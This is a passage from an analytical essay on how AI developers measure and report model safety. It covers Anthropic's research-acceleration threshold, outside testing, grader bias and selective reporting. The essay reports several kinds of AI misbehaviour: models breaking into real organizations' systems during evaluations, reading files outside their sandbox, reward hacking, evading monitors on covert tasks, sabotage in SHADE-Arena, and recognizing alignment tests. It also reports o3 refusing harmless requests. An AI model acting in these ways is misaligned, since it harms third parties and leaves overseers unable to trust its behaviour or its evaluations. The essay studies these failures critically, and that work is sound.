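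thezvi's discussion of the Mythos 5.2 card also gives an estimate of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and says that 32 of 100 refits reached 2 or more. A refit normally means fitting the trend again to resampled data. The interval differs from METR's, so the estimate probably comes from Anthropic's card. The table lists it with the other published estimates.

| Estimated acceleration | Where it comes from | What it covers |
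|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 | Opus 5.5 system card, as reported by thezvi | Anthropic's assessment in September |
| 1.7 | Haiku 5.5 system card, as reported by Infobae | Leaves out the newest unreleased models |
| 1.97 | Private August risk report, as calculated by METR | One leading indicator, for the models of July 15 |
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | METR | Anthropic's models since October 2025, including unreleased ones up to Model 4 |
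| 1.4 | METR, as reported by Bot Mutiny | Models from all developers |
| 1.88 (1.62 to 2.28) | Probably the Mythos 5.2 card, as reported by thezvi | Anthropic's models, probably including Model 4 |

METR's estimate describes a trend that ends with Model 4, though Thezvi treats it as a figure for Model 4 itself, which he considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. Model 4 could have contributed little to the trend, because Anthropic finished training it only in September or October. Most of the AI help behind the measured progress must have come from older and weaker models. If those models brought Anthropic close to a doubling, one would expect Mythos 5.2 to help at least as much, which makes Anthropic's conclusion about it harder to defend. The best defence is that some of the measured acceleration had other causes.

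### Opposite verdicts on the same interval

Anthropic says in the card that it believes internal use of Mythos 5.2 "does not accelerate our aggregate AI R&D progress by a factor of 2". Thezvi replies that nobody could say this with confidence when the interval extends to 2.28. But Anthropic also called its assessment uncertain, so the dispute is partly about what a developer should do when the data are inconclusive.

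The interval runs from 1.62 to 2.28, so the data don't show whether the acceleration is above or below 2. If Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed only when the data show an acceleration above 2, the verdict is "not crossed". If Anthropic must treat the threshold as crossed unless the data show an acceleration below 2, the verdict is "crossed". The same holds for METR's interval, from 1.5 to 2.8. The best estimates, 1.88 and 1.9, are both just below 2, so by those alone the threshold has not been crossed.

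These rules disagree over a wider range of estimates when the measurement is less precise. With the same proportional margins as the 1.88 estimate, they disagree whenever the best estimate is between about 1.65 and 2.32. With METR's wider margins, they disagree between about 1.36 and 2.53. Noisy measurement makes it easier for a developer to carry on as before if it has to act only on proof that it has crossed the line. Requiring the developer to prove that it is still below the line gives it a reason to measure more precisely.

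Requiring proof of safety also has drawbacks. With METR's margins, Anthropic would have to treat an estimated acceleration of 1.4 as a doubling, and the extra precautions might begin years before they were needed. An early warning triggered by almost any sign of progress would also be much less useful.

A developer can weigh the two possible mistakes directly. Let p be the probability that acceleration has reached 2, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. Treating the threshold as crossed has the lower expected cost when

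M/F > (1 − p)/p

If we take the share of refits as a rough probability, p is 0.32 and the right-hand side is about 2.1. Anthropic should then treat the threshold as crossed if missing a real doubling would be more than about twice as bad as taking precautions too soon. Many people would accept that it is, since the threshold is meant to warn of AI development that humans may struggle to control. But the 32% reflects only the uncertainty that refitting captures. Benchmarks may also overstate progress, which would lower p, and the data may lag behind the current pace, which would raise it.

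Anthropic already errs on the side of caution when it is unsure whether a model meets CB-1, its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. For the research threshold, it could state in advance how probable a doubling must be for the threshold to count as met, and which analysis it will use to decide. Without such a rule, staff can choose between an analysis that puts research at 1.4 times the previous pace and one that puts it at 1.9 times after seeing both results.

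### The filing a day later

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its business risks in a filing to the US securities regulator. Zinner compares three versions of the filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred. In the amended filing, Anthropic also said that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold.

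On November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", in contrast to what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The words "observe or expect" mean that Anthropic can act on a forecast. This is sensible because benchmark scores show acceleration only after staff have trained and tested the models that produced it. By then, researchers may already be using a stronger model to build the next one, so a company that waited for the trend to pass 2 beyond doubt would start its precautions late.

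Thezvi agrees that future models will meet the threshold but argues that Anthropic has already met it, and calls the limitations in the card "rather motivated grasping at straws". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also concludes from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the company has met the threshold. Anthropic has a stronger case than thezvi allows, because METR's central figures imply that progress is about 1.6 times what would be expected without AI. But those figures are uncertain enough that the true ratio could be above 2.

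Anthropic's expectations are unlikely to have changed much between November 9 and 10, and it had told investors a week earlier that it might imminently reach the threshold. If it already expected a doubling when it released Mythos 5.2, it had met the policy's test, regardless of that model's effect so far. In the card, Anthropic answered a narrower question about one model, and said that this answer was uncertain and that more on acceleration would follow. Readers had to look in a securities filing for the determination itself. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

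Thezvi also speculates that Anthropic may have deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to keep it under the threshold. The only evidence is that METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released model. Late changes made for ordinary reasons, such as adding safety training or making the model cheaper to run, can reduce some abilities. Weakening the model would also have achieved little, because Anthropic's researchers could keep using stronger internal models, and the company declared the threshold met the next day. Internal records of why staff changed the model, or test scores from the versions in between, could settle the matter.

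### The missing forecasts

Outsiders have even less evidence for judging the filing than for judging the card. Anthropic did not say how much acceleration it expects, when it expects it, or which future models it has in mind. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts for future models, but Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from describing them. The company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

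Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up. Both reasons are plausible for information about methods but apply less to the forecast, since a competitor would learn almost nothing about how to speed up from a statement such as "we expect a factor of 2.5 by next summer". McCandlish said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the Responsible Scaling Policy.

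### What the determination changes

The policy links the threshold to several plans. Anthropic intends to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research and systematic alignment assessments, and wants its own testers to be better at finding jailbreaks than all participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined.

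Anthropic already does some of this monitoring. Business Today reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A live monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the billion or more agent decisions that Anthropic analysed, or more than 21,000 in total. A later review of transcripts sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. As Claude takes on more of the research, models will generate more of the activity that needs checking and do most of the checking too.

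In the November 10 filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies. The policy also recommends more demanding safety measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

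## What outside testers found that internal tests had missed

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results on the same day in August. They found few surprises in the models but discovered a weakness in one of the graders. Outsiders noticed more serious problems in 2026, after models from both companies had broken into real computer systems during tests without the developers realizing it.

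### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's half of the exercise in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini with an early version of the behavioral audit, and ran the same scenarios on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. A helpful-only version of Opus 4 was the investigator. Opus 4 also graded the conversations, about 1,000 with 32 turns each and 250 with 80 turns each.

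On most measures, o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best public models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 was sometimes sycophantic, and in the worst cases models encouraged users who seemed to be delusional. The main complaint about o3 was that it was too cautious. It refused harmless requests in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

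A Claude grader gave o3, a competitor's model, some of the best scores, which is evidence against strong favouritism towards Claude models. The grader saw a model's name only when the model mentioned it, which was rare. A smaller bias is still possible, since o3's lead might have been larger with another grader.

The choice of investigating model affected how o3 compared with the Claude 4 models. Bowman and colleagues also had Sonnet 4 investigate each model 50 times, mostly through short attempts to get harmful answers. In that test, o3 was no better than the Claude 4 models.

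Testing an unfamiliar model also caused mistakes. Anthropic had built its audit software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts, almost certainly because of that software. On SHADE-Arena, the test of secret side tasks, the Claude models were much more successful at sabotage. But the software for that test discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which probably held o3 and o4-mini back. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to such problems. An outside tester can underestimate a model's dangerous abilities because it doesn't know how to get the model to perform at its best.

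In the other half of the exchange, OpenAI (2025) tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Both were slightly better than o3 at following a system prompt when the user's messages conflicted with it. They declined to answer up to 70% of the questions designed to provoke made-up facts, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made up more facts. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

### A grader corrected by hand

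OpenAI's grader made errors on a jailbreak test of 60 forbidden questions, each asked in about 20 versions meant to get past refusals. The grader scored how bad each answer was, and the main metric covered only the worst tenth of attempts. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored a little below o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the failures and concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap. The grader recognized blunt refusals but often failed more tactful ones. In one case, a landlord wanted a respectable way to turn away families, old people and people with disabilities. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 listed only lawful ways to choose tenants and warned that the same rules must apply to everyone, but the grader marked this as a failure. These errors affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models.

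A metric based on the worst attempts magnifies this kind of error. If a model resisted every attack, but the grader wrongly gave the worst mark to 2% of its answers, the average over all answers would be 0.98 out of 1. Nearly all the misjudged answers would fall in the worst tenth, so the average for that tenth, which is the reported score, would be about 0.80. Another model that was just as safe, but whose blunter refusals the grader misjudged only 0.5% of the time, would score about 0.95.

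OpenAI's correction helped a competitor, so self-interest is unlikely to explain it. The review covered only apparent failures, so it couldn't find harmful answers that the grader had passed. The review also suggests that developers can use outside models to test their own graders. OpenAI's grader may have worked well enough on OpenAI's own style of refusal, and staff saw how much style affected its grades when they gave it answers from Claude.

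### What the exchange couldn't show about a release

Every model in the exchange was already on sale, so no result could have delayed a release. Each company tested the other's models through the public API, with some of the usual filters relaxed. That access didn't show what the developer's staff knew before launch, which results worried them or what score would have led them to hold back a release. Anthropic also had to leave out tests that depend on a model's private reasoning.

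The two companies showed each other their results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. This is fair to the company under test, but it also lets it argue over the wording in private.

OpenAI said Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, and it valued the more unusual scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing. Bowman and colleagues were somewhat reassured that the models had been in public use for a while, which made further major surprises seem unlikely. In 2026 the surprises came from newer models, several of them during testing.

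### Break-ins during evaluations

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, covers these cases and another that occurred in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The incidents took place in environments run by third parties, so outside testing can create risks of its own. Anthropic now asks every organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to safety practices.

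Anthropic's first count was incomplete because the AI agents its staff used to search the transcripts missed a set in which the model also had internet access. The staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. In the overlooked transcripts, they found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other internal work, starting with a scan for signs of internet access. People could read very little of this. If the first scan wrongly flagged one transcript in 1,000, it would produce 481,000 false alarms, and one person would need about 20 years of full-time work to read them at five minutes each. Models probably have to do most of the later sorting too, and a search that starts with signs of internet access won't find other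 kinds of misconduct.

In the September card, Anthropic wrote that the publicly disclosed incidents "were caught by external evaluators, not by these internal evaluations". This slightly overstates the outsiders' role. Anthropic's own staff found the fourth incident, though they found it because an outsider was about to see the records. None of these discoveries came from a score on a safety test. Even a grader that judged every transcript in the audit correctly could have missed a test environment elsewhere that was connected to the internet by mistake.

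OpenAI also learned of its most serious incident from an outsider, in this case the victim. In July, its models attacked servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the attack, stopped it and wrote about it publicly on July 16. According to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, OpenAI took several more days to realize its own models were responsible. A victim with weaker security might never have noticed, so the number of known incidents is only a minimum.

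Anthropic had not yet found the January breach when METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That observation about public use was still correct, because the breach involved an early version in a test, but reviewers who count the absence of incidents as evidence need to know how thoroughly anyone has looked for them.

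### Files outside the sandbox

The partner's finding about Fable 5.1 was milder. The partner saw isolated cases of the model reading files outside its sandbox. Anthropic rated them as low severity and said it was reporting them for transparency.

Both the near-final and final snapshots showed this behaviour, so later training had not removed it. The number of runs isn't given, so "isolated cases" could mean two in 50 or two in 50,000, and two in 50 would be far more worrying.

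In November, Anthropic's weakened-sandbox test confirmed the tendency that the partner's few cases had pointed to. Those cases were more direct evidence of it than the audit's average, but they didn't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

Anthropic says the recent cases have increased its "appetite for understanding what our evaluations will and will not catch", and it has added new metrics to the audit. The company could learn more by rebuilding each outside case as an audit scenario and running the older grader on the results. This would show whether the audit missed the misconduct because it lacked the right scenario or because the grader didn't flag it, in which case more scenarios wouldn't have helped.

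### From "very low" to "low"

In its August 2026 risk report, which covered the period up to July 15, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

In the September card, Anthropic says it thought its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation". It raised the rating because the incidents had made it less certain, though it did not give up any of the claims in those arguments.

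This can be a sensible way to respond. If r is the risk when the argument is sound, R the risk when it has a serious flaw, and u the probability of such a flaw, then

overall risk = (1 − u)r + uR

If the risk is r = 0.01% when the argument is right and R = 1% when it is wrong, and the chance that it is wrong is u = 5%, the overall risk is about 0.06%. If an unexpected incident raises u to 20%, the overall risk more than triples, to about 0.21%, although r hasn't changed. Most of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so news about how reliable the company's tests are can matter more than their results.

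Anthropic uses words rather than numbers for its ratings, so readers can't tell whether its estimate rose by a tenth or tenfold. It's also hard to tell what evidence would change the rating again. Anthropic kept it at "low" for Mythos 5.1, although the model succeeded at covert tasks on LinuxArena 1.6 to 2.1 times as often as Claude Mythos Preview. The company justified this by saying it had since replaced its main monitor, Opus 4.6, with the stronger Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview had succeeded in 15% of attempts against the older monitor. Against the newer one, Mythos 5.1 succeeded slightly less often than that with extended reasoning but much more often without it, so the better monitor made up for the difference only when the model used extended reasoning.

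Some critics thought the change of rating drew too much attention. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the risk report's most serious disclosure was that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for about eleven months, until April 2026. Testers inside or outside the company can easily miss that kind of failure. They can show that a safeguard works when it is on, but someone has to check separately that it is on everywhere.

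Anthropic extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents, and it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

### Gray Swan's public tracker

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks that compare models from many developers. Developers rarely publish comparisons of reward hacking across different developers' models.

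iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the main results for reward hacking.

| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The test has 25 scenarios. With one run of each, a single failure would give a rate of 4%, so Gray Swan must have run scenarios more than once to get 0.8%. Nearly all of Fable 5.2's 4.1% could come from one scenario in which it always cheats and GPT-6.2 Astra rarely does, so one unusual scenario could explain the gap between the two. The gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash must have a broader cause, because Gemini must have cheated at least once in 16 or more scenarios if each had the same number of runs.

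The published figures differ slightly. Gray Swan (2026) said at the launch that the lowest rates ranged from 0.7% to 9.5% and named five models, including GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan may have updated its results between the two accounts.

The rates also depend on how Gray Swan decides that a model has cheated. It defines reward hacking in its announcement but doesn't name a grader. An automatic check can establish that a model changed a protected file, but a person or model has to judge whether an odd solution was a clever shortcut or a way around the task. A grader that treats every unexpected solution as cheating could give high rates to models that are merely inventive. That would hardly explain a range from under 1% to over 60%, but it could easily change the order of models whose rates are a few points apart.

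A low cheating rate on a public test also doesn't measure how often a model cheats elsewhere. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated much less when it read that the task belonged to a benchmark. A model that recognized Gray Swan's scenarios could have behaved better for the same reason.

Gray Swan has business ties to the companies it ranks. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers AI developers testing that is "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Anthropic uses Gray Swan's Shade attack tool and its benchmark for prompt injection. Gray Swan says it pays for the tracker's evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also lets others examine and reuse the results.

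OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places for reward hacking. Taking testing seriously may have helped these companies, as may practice on similar tests. Nvidia's results count against favouritism. Gray Swan developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, yet an Nvidia model had the worst result on the prompt-injection test, where attacks on it succeeded 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result. Anthropic's models came slightly behind Google's.

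### When access conditions change the result

Developers can influence an outside test by choosing which version of the product the tester gets. In the September card, Anthropic says external evaluations must now run with its blocking classifiers on, as part of tighter security. Some cybersecurity testers still receive models with weaker safeguards.

In one of Gray Swan's coding tests, most of the results labelled Fable 5.1 came from a different model, Opus 4.8. The test sends prompt-injection attacks, and most of them triggered Anthropic's cyber classifier, which passed the request to Opus 4.8. That model handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response. The attacks succeeded 9.26% of the time overall, but none succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

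The 9.26% is the relevant figure for a programmer using Fable 5.1, apart from any extra protections in the product. It is very weak evidence about the underlying model, which vetted customers can use as Mythos 5.1 with fewer blocks. The zero is also hard to interpret, because the true rate could still be about 0.8% if the 369 requests were independent, and the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks. Anthropic published all of these details, so readers can separate the two models, but a tester who saw only the answers and the product's name might have blamed the wrong one.

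In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks outside testers of its models' abilities to include at least one run through Codex, since users are likely to rely on it. It also advises them on how to get the strongest performance from the models. The tool-use errors in the 2025 exchange show why this is useful, since a poor setup can make a dangerous model look harmless. But testers who used only OpenAI's tool and advice might miss what attackers can do with their own software. OpenAI is right to ask for the Codex run only as a baseline, which leaves room for other setups.

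### Embedded evaluators

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators and committed Anthropic to them. These are outside testers with continuing access to a developer's models, staff or records. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI, which he heads, would match the commitment.

METR's work on Mythos 5.1 shows how limited ordinary testing before a release can be. Anthropic gave METR access to the model and its visible reasoning for ten business days. METR ran three tasks of its own, but it based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also used a source it couldn't disclose.

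METR concluded that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said its work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold. At the front of its card, Anthropic cites METR's findings as "consistent with this assessment" of low risk from automated research. That is accurate, though a reader could easily mistake it for an outside check of the threshold decision. METR also found that the model's result on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, was consistent with an above-trend rise in some research abilities. Anthropic's summary describes the model's effect on research as in line with current trends. Both statements can be true, but METR's more worrying observation appears only in the body of the card.

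With more time and access to company records, METR could examine Anthropic's reasoning as well as its models. In its review of the February risk report, METR pointed out that Anthropic had based its conclusion about research automation mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the relevant tests were saturated. METR's autumn estimate of how far research had accelerated could not have come from a ten-day test of a single model.

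The table compares the conditions in four cases.

| Outside check | What the outsiders had | How the results came out |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 exchange | Public models, with some filters relaxed | Each company published its own report after showing it to the other |
| METR on Mythos 5.1 | Ten business days with the model, plus information from Anthropic | Anthropic printed METR's findings in its system card |
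| METR on research acceleration | Eleven weeks with internal data and interviews | METR published a report with Anthropic's redactions |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Gray Swan's own benchmarks | Gray Swan published with full editorial control |

The outside testers with the most access were also the most restricted in what they could publish. Some restriction is unavoidable because internal records contain trade secrets and security details. But the company under review also decides who the testers are, when they start, which records they see and what they must remove before publication. A tester who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism, even if nobody at the company asks for it.

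However, confidentiality agreements can keep a finding from readers even when the developer would be willing to publish it. Anthropic said it needed a third party's approval to describe the two sandbox observations that Mythos 5 had found missing from the draft card.

Embedded evaluators could answer questions that a system card leaves open, such as which grader prompts staff tried before the final one, how many times they ran a test, and whether anyone reworded a threshold after seeing a result. The developer would have to give them the records of discarded runs as well as finished ones. Before the work starts, it could also agree to a publication date, the permitted reasons for redaction, and the evaluators' right to state how much was removed. Without such terms, readers can't tell whether a report's most important finding was removed.

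### Whether outsiders use the developers' graders

An outside test isn't fully independent if a developer's model grades it. In the 2025 exchange, each company used its own grader, so Claude both investigated and judged OpenAI's models. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 probably also depended on some of Anthropic's grading, though less visibly, through the benchmark scores Anthropic supplied. In Anthropic's CoBench, for instance, a model tries to find the causes of real engineering problems at the company, and a model grades the answers against the causes that engineers identified. If that grader is too generous, even independent evaluators who rely on the scores will overestimate the tested model's ability.

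Outsiders can depend on a developer for other parts of a test. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a jailbreak that worked on all the harmful cyber requests in the test. OpenAI had provided those requests, and the experts built their attack software with OpenAI's Codex. They still found a serious weakness, but the result covers only the kinds of request that OpenAI had thought of.

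Some outside tests don't use a model as a grader. Two researchers outside Anthropic designed ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. A program checks each stage and repeats the exploit under varied conditions, so a lucky or memorized value doesn't count. Anthropic ran this benchmark itself, but anyone with the same access could repeat it without trusting a Claude grader.

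Automatic scores can mislead when a model exploits a loophole in the task, known as reward hacking, and people have to catch it. METR measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. The first figure for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but people reviewed the runs, found that some successes were reward hacking, and cut the estimate to about 6 hours. The correction made the model look less capable and therefore less dangerous.

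Testers who can read a model's reasoning may also find grounds to doubt a perfect score that the answers alone wouldn't give them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples Apollo found at least moderate signs in its reasoning that it recognized an alignment test. Apollo found no such signs in comparison samples without the incentive to do badly. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo such reasoning records since GPT-5.

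If outsiders do work independently, the overlap between their findings and the developer's can give a rough estimate of what both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals that they catch and release. If the developer finds a problems, outsiders find b, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = ab/m

If the developer finds 30 problems and outsiders find 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 50. The two groups have found 34 different problems between them, so about 16 remain. But if both groups use the same grader, they will tend to catch the same obvious problems and miss the same subtle ones. If that raises the overlap to 9, the estimated total falls to about 33, of which they have already found 31. The developer would conclude that only about two problems were left, even though both groups had missed more.

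## How the wish to release could affect graders, thresholds and reporting

Outside testers see only part of what happens before a release. The developer's own staff make most of the choices involved in turning a transcript into a published score, and their company has a commercial interest in releasing the model. The table shows who made those choices in the main cases so far.

| Test | Who chose the grader and wrote its prompt | Who set the threshold | Who read the results and decided what to publish | What an outsider could check |
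|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's behavioral audit | Anthropic | Anthropic published none | Anthropic | A similar test with Petri, but not the original transcripts |
| OpenAI's safe completion tests | OpenAI | OpenAI, whose policies define a safe answer | OpenAI | Published rates for new and older models |
| Google's automated content safety tests | Google | Google | Google | The change from an earlier model |
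| Anthropic's influence-campaign simulation | Anthropic | Anthropic, which doesn't say where the danger range begins | Anthropic | Median scores from 16 of the 48 runs |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic | Anthropic, for its index of Claude's share of the work | Anthropic | Anthropic, and METR subject to Anthropic's redactions | Internal data for METR, published estimates for everyone else |
| The 2025 exchange | Each company, for the other's models | None, since the models were already on sale | Each company, after showing the other its report | The same public models |
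| Gray Swan's tracker | Gray Swan, which names no grader | None | Gray Swan | Results that others may examine and reuse |

In their own pre-release tests, the developers chose the graders, set the thresholds and decided what to report, and readers couldn't check the grader prompts. This gave staff an opportunity to favour a release, but it isn't evidence that they did. They could do so without lying, by revising a grader prompt until the results looked reasonable, deciding what a threshold means after seeing the score, or reporting only some of the results.

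### Picking one grader prompt out of several

Staff must revise grader prompts because first drafts contain mistakes, but they may stop as soon as the failure rate looks acceptable. If they do, even a few revisions can noticeably lower the published rate.

Suppose a model truly fails 2% of the time, and a team has five equally defensible prompts. Each gives an independent, normally distributed estimate centred on 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The lowest of five such estimates is on average 1.163 standard deviations below the centre:

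2% − 1.163 × 0.4 = 1.53%

If the team always chose the lowest estimate, it would report about 1.5% on average, even though none of the five prompts is biased. The lowest estimate would be below the true rate 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵).

The team could also try prompts one at a time and stop at the first result below 2%, instead of comparing all five. It would then need only two attempts on average, and its published rate would average about 1.7%. Few people who had tried two prompts would think they had been searching for a good result.

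Real prompts for the same test share most of their wording and often the same grader model, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller. If the correlation between the estimates were 0.75, the lowest of five would average about 1.8%. But the spread between prompts could be wider than 0.4 points, since equivalent rewordings changed many verdicts in the experiments by Weng and colleagues.

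Picking the lowest estimate also distorts comparisons. If the older model's published rate is an unbiased 2%, an equally safe new model whose lowest estimate is 1.5% will appear to fail a quarter less often. Staff can remove most of this distortion by regrading the older model with the chosen prompt. Running that prompt on fresh transcripts of the new model is less useful, because it removes only the part of the gap that came from luck with the first transcripts. A lenient prompt will undercount failures in the new transcripts too.

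### Deciding afterwards what a threshold means

Anthropic's verdicts on influence campaigns and research acceleration depended on questions that its policies had left open. Other developers have had similar disputes. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases from The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks how AI companies change and break their safety policies.

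In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework then called for safeguards against misalignment, and the company acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to evaluate. Two critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear.

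A numerical threshold doesn't prevent such disputes. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. Grok 4.1 Thinking later scored 49%. Gallagher calls the 49% an honesty rate, but it is presumably a lying rate, since otherwise the comparison with the threshold wouldn't make sense.

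The most direct testimony about incentives comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, crossing a threshold without adequate safeguards could have forced Anthropic to slow down while competitors kept building. Karnofsky said this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. He is well placed to know about the pressure but is not a neutral judge of how his colleagues handled it.

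In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause, which Gallagher counts among the broken promises. The change may also have made honest measurement easier. Nine months later, Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold, which by then led to monitoring and security plans instead of a pause. A company has less reason to dispute a measurement when the consequences of crossing the threshold are mild, but mild consequences also protect people less. A developer can keep severe consequences with less risk of biasing the measurement if the people who judge whether a model has crossed the threshold don't depend on its release.

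### Reporting some results and not others

Staufer and colleagues warn that even technically rigorous evaluations can mislead readers if a developer reports them selectively. Suppose staff run 20 tests on a model that is no safer than its predecessor, and the differences in score are noise with a standard deviation of one point. About half of the tests will show an improvement. If staff publish only those, the reported improvement will average about 0.8 points, even though every figure is correct. Checking only the bad scores for grader errors has a similar effect.

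A developer can also publish results for one model and release another. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed to evaluating any update that materially increased performance. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

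Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated mode had already been running on this new model, which would mean that the public had only the previous model's results for seven days. This is plausible but unconfirmed. Google may well have done the further evaluations, but it hadn't published the results for readers to judge.

### Training against the graders

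A developer can also inflate a score by training the model against the grader used in the final test. Suppose a model fails in 10% of conversations, and the grader catches 80% of those failures with no false alarms. The measured failure rate is 8%. If training removes 90% of the failures that the grader catches, the measured rate drops to 0.8%, but the true rate drops only to 2.8%, because training never penalized the failures that the grader missed.

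The grader now catches only 29% of the remaining failures (0.8/2.8), so an accuracy figure from before the training no longer applies. If the model learns to fail in ways that the grader misses, and these failures replace half of the removed ones, the measured rate is still 0.8%, but the true rate is 6.4% instead of 2.8%. This is a practical concern because Opus 4.8 has occasionally speculated about how to satisfy a grader.

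Developers can reduce the problem by using different scenarios, prompts and graders for evaluation than for training, as OpenAI partly did with its jailbreak attackers. Separate prompts alone may not be enough, because a model that grades both the training and the test may miss the same faults under both prompts.

Staff can also gradually undo the separation by repeatedly changing the training in response to the same evaluation. A second evaluation that they run only once, just before the release decision, would avoid this.

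### Critics' evidence and the published bad news

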